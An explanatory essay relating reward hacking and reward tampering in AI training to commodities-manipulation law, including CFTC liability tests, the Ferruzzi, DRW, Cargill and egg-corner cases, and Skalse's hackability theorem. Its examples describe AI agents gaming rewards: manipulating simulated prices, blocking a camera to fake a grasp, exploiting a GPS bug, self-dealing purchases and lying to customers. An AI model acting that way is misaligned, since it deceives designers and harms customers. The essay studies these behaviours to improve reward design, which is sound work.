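# Which real-world outcomes can an AI agent manipulate when it is rewarded on them? A test drawn from commodities law

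## Rewards and futures contracts that pay on a measured outcome

In reinforcement learning, an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards later. When the reward depends on an event in the world, such as a trading profit, a capable agent may earn it by moving the thing measured or corrupting the measurement, without doing what its designers wanted. Traders in futures markets have a similar opportunity, because a futures contract pays according to a price, which a large enough trader can move. In the United States, a federal statute has governed trading in grain futures since 1923, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) now regulates futures markets. Courts and regulators have had a century to work out which prices a trader can manipulate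 and what counts as manipulation, and designers of AI rewards now face much the same questions.

### Outcome-based rewards

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains reinforcement learning using the example of a household robot that has to put away a mug. The robot receives a positive reward for actions that bring the mug closer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it. Over many attempts, and without needing to be told how to hold a mug, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. Training adjusts this policy towards the highest total reward over the long run.

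A trainer can base the reward on a judgement of conduct, as when a person compares two answers from a chatbot and marks the better one. The trainer can instead use an outcome-based reward signal, which is a score that depends on something that happens in the world and not on anyone's opinion of how the agent behaved. This is attractive partly because of an assumption that, for many tasks, it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption explicitly. For example, a person can recognise a won game without knowing which moves won it. In the paper's proposal, the reward is still learned from a person's feedback, but an outcome-based signal can come from a market, an event or an instrument instead.

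The clearest case is an agent rewarded on its trading profit. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) describes such an agent, which learned to profit by moving prices in a simulated market.

An agent can also be rewarded on a resolved forecast. It states a probability, and once the event has happened or failed to happen, a formula turns the forecast and the outcome into a reward. *FutureWorld* (2026) is a training environment that does this with live events. On a daily cycle, it stores forecasts, retrieves the outcomes of events that have resolved, computes the rewards and updates the model. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained language models in a similar way with proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster its best expected score for reporting the probability it believes. The best known is the Brier score, a penalty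 of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.7 therefore receives a penalty of 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it does not.

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts, but it can also reward a forecaster for influencing the event. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is smallest when p = q, where it equals q(1 − q). That is 0.25 for an event as uncertain as a coin toss and zero for a certain one, so a forecaster able to push the event towards certainty would do better than one that only reported honestly. The models in *Future-as-Label* had little chance to do this, because they produced only forecasts, from information that predated the event. An agent with a browser and a bank account would have more opportunity. It could also easily trade on its forecasts. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict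 the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that its model's bets would have returned over 10% in a simulation of trading on the prediction market Polymarket.

The last example is a sensor reading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that has to reach a destination and has a GPS receiver that reports whether it has arrived. The reward depends on the receiver, but the passenger cares about where the car is.

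### Futures contracts

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a commodity at a later date for a price that the parties fix now. The buyer, who holds the long side, gains if the price rises, and the seller, who holds the short side, gains if it falls. The CFTC's *Economic Purpose of Futures Markets and How They Work* gives the example of a Kansas farmer who expects to harvest 50,000 bushels of wheat and worries that the price will drop before then. December wheat is trading at $3.50 a bushel and one contract covers 5,000 bushels, so the farmer sells ten contracts. By harvest the price has fallen to $3.00, and the farmer buys ten contracts back, which cancels the position and leaves a gain of 50 cents a bushel, or $25,000. If the local price is also $3.00, the farmer sells the wheat for $150,000, bringing the total to $175,000, the same as the crop would have fetched at $3.50.

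The farmer's stake, meaning the change in payoff when the price moves by one unit, is $500 for every cent. To hold a futures position, traders post only a deposit, called margin, which is typically between 2% and 10% of a contract's value. At the $650 per contract in the CFTC's example, the farmer needs $6,500 to hold a position worth $175,000. A clearing house, which takes the other side of every trader's contract, adds each day's gains to the farmer's account and subtracts each day's losses.

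Most traders leave the market as the farmer did, by making the opposite trade. A contract that stays open to the end is settled by physical delivery or in cash. Under physical delivery, the short hands over wheat at a place the exchange has approved, and the long pays for it. Few contracts get that far, but the possibility of delivery keeps the futures price close to the price of real wheat. Under cash settlement, according to the CFTC's *Futures Glossary*, the short pays the long a cash amount instead of delivering goods. The amount depends on an index or price, and the contract specifies the procedure. Over the life of the contract, the long gains N × (S − F), where N is the quantity, or stake, F is the price agreed at the start, and S is the settlement value, the final number on which the contract pays. The short's gain is the same amount with the sign reversed.

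The exchange, rather than either side of the contract, determines S, often from someone else's figures, according to *cash settlement vs physical delivery*, an explanation by CME Group, the largest American operator of futures exchanges. For most traditional farm contracts, the exchange averages the prices of trades made during a short period on the last day, giving larger trades more weight. That period is the settlement window, and the market in which the trades take place is the reference market. The window can be very short, as with the Southern Yellow Pine lumber contract, whose daily price comes from trades in the thirty seconds before 3 p.m.

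The final price of the same lumber contract is instead based on weekday assessments by Fastmarkets, a price reporting agency that studies sales, bids and offers among lumber traders. The exchange averages the assessments for roughly the first half of the month. In January 2025, the ten assessments were between $414 and $440 and averaged $428.40. A $10 error in one of them would have moved the final price of every open contract by $1. CME Group acknowledges that the final price will probably be skewed if the industry cannot rely on the assessments.

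An event contract typically pays $1 if an event occurs before a set date and nothing if it does not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). The reward for a resolved forecast works in almost the same way, except that it is a training signal instead of money.

### From action to payoff

Futures contracts and outcome-based rewards share a structure, which can be written as a chain:

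action → outcome in the world → measurement → settlement value → payoff

| | Lumber contract | Trading profit | Resolved forecast | Sensor reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Buying or selling lumber | Placing orders | Forecasting, and anything else the agent can do | Driving |
| Outcome in the world | Prices that mills obtain | Trades and market prices | The event occurs or does not | The car's true position |
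| Measurement | Daily assessments | The exchange's price record | The source that reports the event | The GPS receiver |
| Settlement value | Average of the assessments | Profit over the period | 1 or 0 | Recorded position |
| Payoff | Cash from short to long | Reward | Reward | Reward |

A short seller in a cash-settled contract must pay whatever the settlement procedure yields, and a trainer who has fixed the reward formula and started the training run is likewise committed to whatever reward the formula yields. The agent is like the holder of the long position, because its reward grows as the measured outcome improves. The trainer delivers the reward as changes to the model, which strengthen whatever behaviour came before the reward, even if that behaviour was a trick.

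The comparison is not perfect. A short seller loses from any rise in the price, honest or not, whereas a trainer is happy to reward good work and loses only when the measurement no longer reflects the quality of the work. The trainer also usually sets the terms of the reward, while a short seller trades on terms written by an exchange. Finally, a short seller can get out by buying back the contract at the going price, and a trainer can stop the run or discard the reward if someone notices the problem in time.

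Everitt and colleagues offer a way to find the exposed parts of such a chain. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if the agent can cause it and the event raises the reward the agent observes. For a trader, the two conditions are power over the settlement value and a stake in it. Everitt and colleagues draw the situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Influencing a quantity can be an instrumental goal only if the quantity lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its reward. Such a path does not prove that the agent has this goal, because an arrow marks only a possible influence and the actual effect may be zero. For example, there is a path from every farmer's planting decision to the price of wheat, but hardly any single farmer can move that price.

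### Reward hacking and reward tampering

Reward hacking is getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Reward tampering is interfering with the process that measures or computes the reward. Leike and colleagues trace hacking to two sources, tampering and "reward gaming", in which the agent exploits a mistake in what the reward function rewards. Everitt and colleagues first distinguish tampering from gaming, then concede that feeding a reward function false input is also a way of gaming it. In Leike and colleagues' simpler usage, all tampering is hacking, but an agent can hack a reward without tampering. Reward hacking persists in larger models. Dharna and colleagues collected cases from modern systems and concluded that greater capability can make it worse.

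Hacking without tampering belongs at the start of the chain, between the action and the outcome. The outcome really happens and the instruments record it correctly, but the agent brought it about in a way nobody wanted. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives market manipulation as a hypothetical example. A policy rewarded for making money on the stock market might earn the most reward by illegal means such as spoofing (placing orders one intends to cancel, to give a false impression of demand) or quote stuffing (flooding an exchange with orders and cancellations). The paper also gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is rewarded for new scientific findings and falsifies its data.

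An agent can tamper with the measurement of an outcome. The imagined car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and stops driving. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent on a small grid earns reward for bringing diamonds to a goal area, but the reward depends only on the four squares in the agent's view. The agent can add fake diamonds to that view, like taping pictures to a camera lens. It earns the most reward by covering all four squares with fakes and walking to the goal.

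A robot has to be able to turn its head, so some changes in what its camera sees are legitimate. Everitt and colleagues therefore ask whether the agent has changed the relationship between the reading and the facts that matter to the task beyond the range the designers intended. In a real case from 2017, which Ngo and colleagues retell, human supervisors rewarded a simulated claw for grabbing a ball, and the claw learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grab the ball. The camera was working, but Everitt and colleagues count holding a picture in front of a working camera as tampering, and by that reasoning what the claw did probably counts too.

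An agent can also attack the later step that turns the settlement value into a payoff. In the video game Super Mario World, certain sequences of moves let a player run arbitrary code, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score. The equivalent in a futures market would be breaking into the clearing house's computers and editing the accounts.

Market manipulation is harder to classify as gaming or tampering than any of these. The trades took place, the exchange recorded them accurately and the profit is real, which suggests gaming. But a price also measures what buyers and sellers think a thing is worth. A designer who rewards profit as evidence of good judgement relies on that measurement, and a trade made only to shift the price corrupts it. A purchase in the last thirty seconds of the lumber market's day is both an event in the market and part of the measurement. Commodities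 law can leave this unresolved, because it treats a price as artificial if it does not reflect the legitimate forces of supply and demand, whether a trader distorted it with large purchases or with false information. The designer of a reward does need to distinguish gaming from tampering, because they require different fixes. Leike and colleagues expect a more accurate reward function to cure gaming, at least in principle, whereas tampering calls for stronger protection of the hardware, the software and the human feedback behind the reward.

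### The regulator and its two questions

The CFTC is an independent US government agency that oversees the markets in derivatives, which are contracts such as futures, options and swaps whose value depends on something else (CFTC, 2026). It registers exchanges, writes rules for them and for traders, and brings cases against people who break those rules. Two of the questions it deals with matter for AI rewards.

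The liability test determines, after the fact, whether a particular trader manipulated a price. The CFTC reaffirmed its four-part form in 2011. The trader must have been able to influence prices and must have specifically intended to create a price that does not reflect legitimate supply and demand. An artificial price must also have existed, and the trader must have caused it.

The susceptibility test is whether a contract is readily susceptible to manipulation, judged before trading starts and regardless of who might trade it. Federal regulations place this requirement on the exchange, which may list "only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation" (*§ 38.200 Core Principle 3* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of those regulations).

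Until 2000, an exchange needed the CFTC's approval to list a new futures contract. According to the Congressional Research Service, an exchange may now certify that the contract complies with the law and begin trading it without a review. The exchange that designed the contract is therefore usually the first to apply the susceptibility test.

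## Telling manipulation from good performance

A shop owner who rewards an AI agent on sales wants the agent to raise sales, and the agent could learn nothing from the reward if it had no effect on sales. Being able to affect the outcome therefore cannot by itself be manipulation. The same is true of traders: a miller who buys a large amount of wheat pushes the price up a little and has done nothing wrong.

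Courts have had to find something else that separates manipulation from ordinary trading. The Commodity Exchange Act, the main US statute on futures, makes manipulation a felony but does not define it. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois wrote in *In Re Soybean Futures Litigation* (1995) that Congress apparently feared clever traders would get around any list of forbidden acts.

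### The four elements

Courts generally use the four-part liability test that the CFTC stated in *In re Cox*, a 1987 decision about wheat futures. The test requires the ability to influence prices, an artificial price, causation and specific intent.

The soybean case shows how the elements work in practice. Ferruzzi, an Italian conglomerate that processed and exported soybeans, built up large holdings of soybeans and soybean futures around the time of the 1988 drought. In July 1989 the Chicago Board of Trade ordered it to sell off its July futures, and other traders then sued it for manipulating the July and August prices. Ferruzzi asked the court to dismiss the claim without a trial. The court refused because the facts on every element were in dispute, so its ruling leaves open whether Ferruzzi manipulated the prices.

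Ferruzzi argued that a trader has the ability to influence futures prices only if it controls both the futures and the goods that sellers could deliver. The court thought this too narrow. The other traders also accused Ferruzzi of exaggerating its need for soybeans, partly by continuing to report about 200,000 metric tons of exports to the Soviet Union after the buyer had cancelled. False news of demand can also raise a price, and a trader who spreads it may need a smaller position.

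Almost none of the argument was about causation, and on that point Ferruzzi's lawyers mainly said that nobody can cause an artificial price that does not exist. Specific intent means acting in order to cause an artificial price, and merely seeking the best price for one's goods does not prove it.

Ability and causation do little to distinguish good AI agents from bad ones, since any agent that succeeds at its task can influence the outcome and does cause it. Intent is hard to establish even for a company with letters and memos, and harder still for a learned policy. The artificial price is the only part of the test that might let us tell good performance from manipulation by looking at the outcome.

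### How courts look for an artificial price

Nobody can observe the price that legitimate supply and demand would have produced, so courts compare the suspect price with the price of the same contract in earlier years, the prices of contracts that expire later, the cash price of the goods, and prices in other places. The differences between such prices, which traders call spreads, are often better evidence of manipulation than the price itself. For example, a drought makes soybeans more expensive everywhere, so it does not obviously explain a price rise that occurs only in Chicago.

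The traders who sued Ferruzzi said that the spread between July and August futures had reached record levels, that Chicago prices were abnormally high compared with those elsewhere, and that futures prices had stopped following cash prices. Ferruzzi replied that such spreads had occurred before and that the two markets still moved closely together. The Illinois district court accepted that this kind of evidence was enough to justify a trial, but noted that the CFTC had itself described the comparison of futures with cash prices as "only a crude measuring tool".

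The distortion was much harder to measure. The traders' main expert, Thomas Hieronymous, estimated that the July price was 37 cents a bushel too high on June 1, $1.13 too high on July 5 and 61 cents too high on July 11. Asked under oath how he had reached these figures, he referred to a "massive matrix of information" in his head. He later supplied a method in which he treated the futures held by one Ferruzzi company as artificial demand, expressed them as a share of the available supply, and used an assumed relationship between demand and price to convert that share into cents. He conceded in his report that nobody could say precisely what the true prices would have been. The court openly doubted the daily figures but let his evidence stand for the time being.

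The traders also argued that they didn't need a benchmark. In a footnote in *Indiana Farm Bureau* (1982), the CFTC had written that a price affected by an illegitimate factor is necessarily artificial, so one should look at the causes of a price more than at its level. On this view, proving Ferruzzi's misconduct would also have proved that the price was artificial. The court refused to merge the two elements and told the traders to provide objective evidence about prices.

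The footnote could be criticized as circular. Manipulation means creating an artificial price, a price is artificial if something illegitimate affected it, and a purchase is presumably illegitimate if the buyer made it in order to manipulate. Someone who did not already know which purchases were manipulative could not use these definitions to find out. The problem is less serious for a false report, because we can show that a report is false without referring to prices. It is most serious for real purchases made openly, which also look most like good trading.

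### Rival accounts

Breaking the circle requires explaining what is wrong with manipulation without relying on the word "legitimate". Many writers have tried, and the economist Craig Pirrong remarks that there may be more definitions of manipulation than people who have written about it.

In *Should the Law Prohibit Manipulation in Financial Markets?* (1991), Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued that manipulative trades can't be told apart from legitimate ones by looking at the trades themselves. A purchase made to push up a price and a purchase made because the buyer thinks the price is too low are both real, both have a willing seller, and both tend to raise the price. If only the buyer's intent distinguishes them, a rule against manipulation has to depend on intent, which is hard to prove, and the rule may scare off honest traders. Fischel and Ross also argued that manipulation tends to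 defeat itself, because manipulators raise the price as they buy and lower it as they sell. They concluded that the law should drop the concept of manipulation, leave real trades alone and treat fictitious ones as fraud.

The premise about self-defeat is the weak one, because it holds only if the trader has no large stake in anything besides the goods being traded. Suppose a trader overpays by $20,000 during a settlement window, which raises the settlement value and adds $100,000 to the payout on the trader's futures. The trader loses money on the purchases but makes $80,000 overall. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021) builds its definition on this pattern, with three parts: an intentional act (the "trigger"), the price movement it causes (the "nexus"), and a position that gains from the movement (the "target"). The typical trigger is uneconomic trading, meaning trades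 that make no sense on their own.

That gives investigators something to look for besides a state of mind. It is not conclusive, because traders also accept losses for innocent reasons. For example, an airline desperate to fix its fuel costs before a board meeting may overpay and also happen to hold other contracts that gain.

Pirrong relies on market power instead. In a competitive market, each trader is too small to affect the price. A trader large enough to move the price can push it away from the competitive level, and Pirrong defines manipulation as intentional conduct that causes or widens such a divergence. The benchmark is then a price that economists can try to estimate, and nobody has to decide which motives are legitimate.

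In *Detecting Manipulation in Futures Markets*, Pirrong argues that the use of market power leaves recognisable traces. The price of the expiring contract rises relative to later contracts, and the price at the delivery point rises relative to prices elsewhere. Unusually large shipments arrive at the delivery point. Once the manipulator sells out, the price there collapses, which traders call "burying the body". An export boom would also raise soybean prices, but it would do so at the Gulf of Mexico and on the East Coast as well as in Chicago, and it would draw beans out of Chicago instead of holding them there.

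Pirrong tested these predictions on the Ferruzzi episode and found it very unlikely that the prices and shipments of May and July 1989 came from a competitive market. This counts against the view, which Pirrong attributes to *Indiana Farm Bureau* and *Cox*, that price data cannot settle such cases. But these price and shipment patterns result from a trader taking too many deliveries. A trader who spreads a rumour, or buys heavily for half a minute, may not produce them.

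Albert Kyle and S. Viswanathan, in *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation* (2008), base their definition on two functions of markets. Accurate prices show where resources are needed, and liquidity, the ability to trade quickly and cheaply, lets people pass on risks they do not want. Ordinary trading often helps one function and harms the other. For example, someone who knows more than everyone else makes prices more accurate by trading, but also makes others wary of trading. Kyle and Viswanathan would therefore treat a strategy as illegal manipulation only if the trader intends a scheme that reduces both price accuracy and liquidity. This test protects the well-informed trader, but it also permits a scheme that badly distorts a price while leaving the market liquid.

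The law professor Gina-Gail Fletcher objects to making intent central. According to a summary by CAIA, a professional association for investment analysts, Fletcher argues that this approach is too broad because it punishes failed attempts that harmed nobody. On this view, the law should protect a natural price, one that reflects real supply and demand. This argument is a good reason to keep the artificial-price element, though someone still has to work out what the natural price was.

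Accounts based on intent are the least convenient for an AI reward, because a trainer has to decide what to reinforce whether or not the agent intended anything. Pirrong and Fletcher both compare the outcome with what it would have been without the distortion, and a trainer can sometimes make that comparison by experiment.

### The DRW case

In *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018), a federal court in New York had to decide whether a trader can deliberately move a settlement price without making it artificial. DRW Investments, a trading firm headed by Donald Wilson, held the long side of an interest rate futures contract that few people traded. When there were no trades, the exchange could use bids posted during a short window at the end of the day to set the daily settlement price. DRW posted bids in that window. Nobody accepted them, but the settlement price rose and money moved from the shorts' accounts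 to DRW's.

The CFTC regarded this as plain manipulation because DRW could move the price, did move it and meant to. In *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove Up Manipulation*, Aitan Goelman, a former director of enforcement at the CFTC, describes DRW's efforts to move the price as admitted and successful.

DRW argued in its defence that the price had been wrong before it started bidding. When there were no bids, the exchange took the price from a similar kind of contract that handled margin payments differently. In DRW's contract, the long side tended to receive cash when interest rates were high and pay it out when they were low. DRW thought the exchange's price left out this advantage.

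Judge Richard Sullivan ruled for DRW on every claim. The law firm Skadden (2018) reports that he rejected the theory that trading intended to influence a price is illegitimate in itself, which would make the price artificial by definition. He found that DRW had a legitimate economic rationale for its bids. A&O Shearman's *CFTC Declines To Appeal Ruling* explains that the CFTC needed independent proof of an artificial price but did not show that DRW had bid at artificial prices.

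Suppose, using invented numbers, that the exchange's usual method gives a settlement price of 100, the contract is worth 106, and DRW bids 103. The bid raises the settlement price by 3 and cuts its error from 6 to 3. If the contract is worth only 100, the same bid raises the error from 0 to 3. DRW's purpose and its profit for the day could be the same in both cases, so a court needs evidence of what the contract was worth to tell them apart.

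The accounts based on the quality of prices would probably agree with the judge. A genuine bid adds liquidity because it gives other people someone to sell to. If DRW was right about the contract's value, its bids also made the price more accurate. And it is not uneconomic to bid 103 for something worth 106.

The judge was right to treat intent and artificiality as separate questions. If intending to move a price were enough to make it artificial, every agent that pursued its reward competently would be a manipulator. But the ruling does not settle the law. Skadden points out that it conflicts with several CFTC settlements with financial institutions, in which the agency treated trading intended to affect a settlement price as attempted manipulation even if the trader was also hedging. The CFTC did not appeal, so no higher court has resolved the conflict. Goelman thinks the ruling makes manipulation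 even harder to prove. A firm can also usually find some economic rationale for a trade afterwards, and the ruling gives it a reason to prepare one.

### Rewards that no agent can hack

Researchers in reinforcement learning have a benchmark that courts lack, at least on paper. They can write down a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, beside the proxy reward that the agent receives. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, used this to define a safe proxy. Let J₁(π) be the total true reward that policy π can expect and J₂(π) the total proxy reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

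J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite order. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and an agent that improves its proxy score can never lower the true reward. An unhackable proxy may still score two policies equally when the true reward does not, so it can ignore some differences that matter.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner.

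This suggests that a designer can leave things out of a reward if the omissions are small enough. The main theorem shows that this hardly ever works once the agent may also choose at random. Suppose a shop's agent has only three policies:

| Policy | True reward | Reward for sales |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Use a sales trick | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Give excellent service | 1 | 1 |

Both columns rank the policies in the same order, so the pair is unhackable. Suppose the agent can also choose at random at the start, giving excellent service with probability 0.4 and otherwise doing nothing. The expected reward of this mixture is 0.4 in both columns. The trick scores higher than the mixture on sales (0.6 to 0.4) but lower on true reward (0.2 to 0.4), so the pair is now hackable. To rule out every such mixture, the trick must have the same relative position between doing nothing and excellent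 service in both columns. If this holds for all policies, the proxy ranks everything exactly as the true reward does.

Skalse and colleagues prove a more general version for policies that choose each action from the current state alone. They assume finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The set of available policies must also contain an "open set", which roughly means that the agent can adjust some policy's action probabilities slightly in any direction. Under these conditions, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the available policies identically, or if one of the rewards gives them all the same score. The theorem needs no assumption about how actions change the environment. It also holds if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies.

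The result reverses if the agent has a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently. There is then always an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor a perfect copy of the true ranking. But the theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and gives no reason to think that sales, profit or any other outcome a designer can measure is such a proxy.

The paper acknowledges that its definition is strict, perhaps too strict. A single reversed pair of policies makes a reward hackable, however slight the harm and however unlikely the agent is to find the policy. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies that do much good for little reward. If a dishwashing robot could solve climate change, its reward would be hackable, even though the robot is very unlikely to find the solution while learning to wash dishes. A hackable reward does not always lead to hacking.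 In an earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues, which the paper describes, training on hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

Hackability therefore cannot replace the artificial-price element. It is a property of a reward that one can establish before any agent has acted, as with the susceptibility test for contracts. A sales reward is hackable whether a particular agent cheats or serves customers well.

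### Control incentives

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which trace with arrows how an agent's decisions could affect its reward. In a diagram of the shop, one path would run from the agent's decision through service quality and customers' purchases to recorded sales and reward. Another would run through the agent's own purchases to recorded sales and reward. A third would pass through customers' beliefs about the products.

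Each quantity along these chains may carry a control incentive, meaning that the agent could get more reward by influencing it. The graphical rule gives the same result for service quality, self-dealing and customers' false beliefs, because all of them lie between the decision and the reward. The rule therefore does not distinguish influence the designer wants from influence the designer does not want, and removing every control incentive would leave the agent with no reason to do its job.

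Everitt and colleagues need information that the arrows don't contain to separate the two. They distinguish the reward the agent observes from the reward the designer intended, and assume that the designer expects them to match under certain conditions. For example, the designer may assume that the agent will not alter the program that computes the reward or the feedback used to train it. The agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. The same idea works for outcomes. A shop owner who rewards sales assumes, usually without saying so, that the buyers are real customers who know roughly what they are getting.

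### Defining an artificial outcome

An outcome is artificial if the agent moved the settlement value by a method that would have moved it just as far even if what the designer wanted had been absent. The artificial part is the difference between the actual settlement value and what it would have been if the agent had not used that method but had otherwise acted the same.

The definition avoids the circularity in *Indiana Farm Bureau* because it depends on what the designer wanted rather than on legitimacy or the agent's intent. The designer has to state what they wanted before seeing the results. This is an advantage over futures law, where courts have to reconstruct what a market price is for because the price has no designer.

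A shop normally sells 1,000 items a month, and its owner wants more purchases by outside customers who understand what they are buying. An agent answers questions faster and fixes late deliveries, and sales rise to 1,100. Better service would not lead people to buy goods they did not want, so none of the increase is artificial. The agent raised sales deliberately, to earn its reward, as the owner intended.

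Another agent has a purchasing account and buys 200 items from the shop, which raises recorded sales to 1,200. Sales would have risen by 200 even if no customer had wanted anything, so the whole increase is artificial. Checking the sales record for errors would not reveal this, because the record is accurate. The case is harder to judge if the agent has a use for the items, much as Ferruzzi said it needed its soybeans. The owner can then apply a test based on Pirrong's observation that a commercial manipulator takes delivery at prices above what the goods would cost elsewhere or later. An agent that pays its own shop $12 for tape available next door at $8 is probably buying it to raise the sales figure.

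A third agent tells customers that a cheap jacket is waterproof. It sells 150, including 30 to people who would have bought the jacket anyway. The lie added 120 sales, all of them artificial, because it would have worked just as well if no informed customer had wanted the jacket. The sales are real purchases by outsiders, so a rule against self-dealing would not cover them. Returns might reveal the lie, and a wave of refunds after the month closes would correspond to "burying the body" in commodities manipulation.

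If DRW was right about the contract's value, its bids were not manipulation under this test, which is also what the judge concluded. Anyone could accept the bids, so if the contract had been worth only 100, the shorts could have profited by selling to DRW at 103. DRW could have kept the price there only by buying whatever they offered. The contract's value therefore limited how far the bids could move the price. That limit is weak in a market with very few traders, so separate evidence of the value is useful there.

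Whether a sale counts as artificial can depend on the owner's purpose. If an agent offers a steep discount in the last week of March, some customers will buy then what they would have bought in April. That serves an owner who needs cash by the end of March. But if the owner uses monthly sales to judge whether the shop is becoming more popular, the sales moved from April are artificial. An owner who cared only about this month's revenue would even have to accept the jacket sales as genuine. The agent would still have defrauded the customers, but the problem would be what the owner asked for, and measuring sales better would not fix it.

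## Corners and squeezes

Courts find an artificial price hardest to identify when every purchase was real and made in the open. The extreme case is a corner, in which one trader buys so much of a commodity that people who have promised to deliver it cannot get enough from anyone else.

### How a corner works

Suppose wheat is worth $5.00 a bushel, and traders have sold futures contracts for 10 million bushels, all of them to one buyer. The approved warehouses hold 12 million bushels, so the sellers could deliver everything they owe. The buyer then purchases 9 million of those bushels in the ordinary cash market. Everyone else together owns only 3 million, which leaves some sellers with nobody to turn to except the buyer:

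10 − (12 − 9) = 7 million bushels

Sellers who owe those 7 million bushels can buy wheat from the buyer and deliver it back, or they can pay the buyer to cancel their contracts, and the buyer sets the price either way.

The price still can't rise above the cost of the sellers' next best option. If they can bring in wheat from another city for $5.60 a bushel, the buyer can charge them just under that. If no wheat can arrive in time, the limit is the cost of defaulting. At $5.60, the buyer collects an extra 60 cents on 7 million bushels, or $4.2 million. But the buyer also has to sell 12 million bushels of wheat, including 3 million that the sellers got from other owners and delivered. If selling that much lowers the price of wheat by 20 cents a bushel, the buyer loses $2.4 million of the gain and keeps $1.8 million.

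The corner works only if the buyer owns more than 2 million bushels, because otherwise the sellers can get all the wheat they owe from the rest of the market. If the sellers had owed 15 million bushels, the buyer would not have needed to own any wheat, because the sellers could not have obtained 3 million of those bushels from anyone. This is a squeeze, which the Illinois district court describes as a lesser form of a corner, in which the buyer dominates the futures but a drought, heavy demand or some other force has limited the supply of goods.

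### Eggs and wheat

The leading case on corners is *Great Western Food Distributors, Inc. v. Brannan* (1953), decided by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In late 1947 Great Western bought December egg futures in Chicago and sold January ones, so it would profit if the December price rose relative to the January price. Its share of the open December contracts grew from a third at the start of December to about 60% by the middle of the month, because other buyers were closing their positions faster. It also bought eggs, and by December 22, the day before trading ended, it owned 51% of the refrigerated eggs in Chicago. Of the 230 short positions still open, 113 could not be settled without it.

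The government offered three kinds of evidence that the price was abnormal. The court rejected the first, that December prices were too high for the supply and demand of the time, because the government supplied no prices for October or November and did not compare market conditions with those of the year before. It accepted the other two. The second was that December eggs ended 5.94 cents a dozen above January eggs, against an average of 1.85 cents in earlier and later years. Great Western replied that the 1930s had depressed all such differences, but the gap was also unusual as a percentage. The third was that fresh eggs, which normally cost about 4 cents more than refrigerated futures, cost only half a cent more.

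As evidence of intent, the court relied on an investigator's account of an interview with Nathaniel Hess, who directed the trading. According to the investigator, Hess described gradually raising December prices until the company could sell out at a wider gap. Hess disputed this, but the court left judgments of credibility to the officials who had heard the witnesses. It upheld an order that barred Great Western, Hess and the company's floor trader from the futures markets for a year.

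Cargill, one of the world's largest grain traders, did not need to buy up the wheat. It built a long position of 1.93 million bushels in Chicago's May 1963 wheat contract (Harrington, 1981, *The Manipulation of Commodity Futures Prices*). Its sales of wheat to Spain left only about 50,000 bushels of soft red winter wheat, the cheapest kind that sellers could deliver, in the Chicago market, and most of that was in Cargill's own warehouses. Near the end of the last day of trading, Cargill held 62% of the long contracts and offered to sell at 8 cents above the current price. It eventually settled most of the remaining contracts at about 15 cents above the cash price.

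In *Cargill, Incorporated v. Hardin* (1971), the Eighth Circuit upheld the finding of manipulation. According to Harrington, the court saw nothing illegal in acquiring the position or in selling wheat to Spain. It was manipulation because Cargill waited until the last minutes and then demanded an unusually high price. To decide whether the price was artificial, the court asked whether the rise in the last two days had any precedent in the previous nine years. It also compared the May price with the July price, the price in Kansas City and the cash price.

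Cargill objected that the last buyer left in a market always holds 100% of the contracts. This is true, so a large share at the end of trading proves little unless we also know what else the sellers could have done.

### Emergency orders in silver and soybeans

An exchange can intervene before a contract expires, years before a court decides whether there was manipulation. In 1979 the brothers Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt accumulated huge holdings of silver and silver futures. In January 1980, with silver near $50 an ounce, the New York exchange Comex restricted trading to orders that closed existing positions. This kept new buyers out, and the price fell. The Hunts had bought on margin and could not deposit the extra money required as the price dropped. They lost over $1 billion. In 1988 a jury found that they had conspired to manipulate the price.

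The Chicago Board of Trade took similar action against Ferruzzi in 1989. The Illinois district court found that in mid-May Ferruzzi held about 90% of the long contracts for May soybeans and at least 14.5 million bushels of actual beans in Chicago and Toledo. It also held 13 million bushels of July futures. Even by its own account, it owned at least 73% of the beans in the exchange's approved warehouses.

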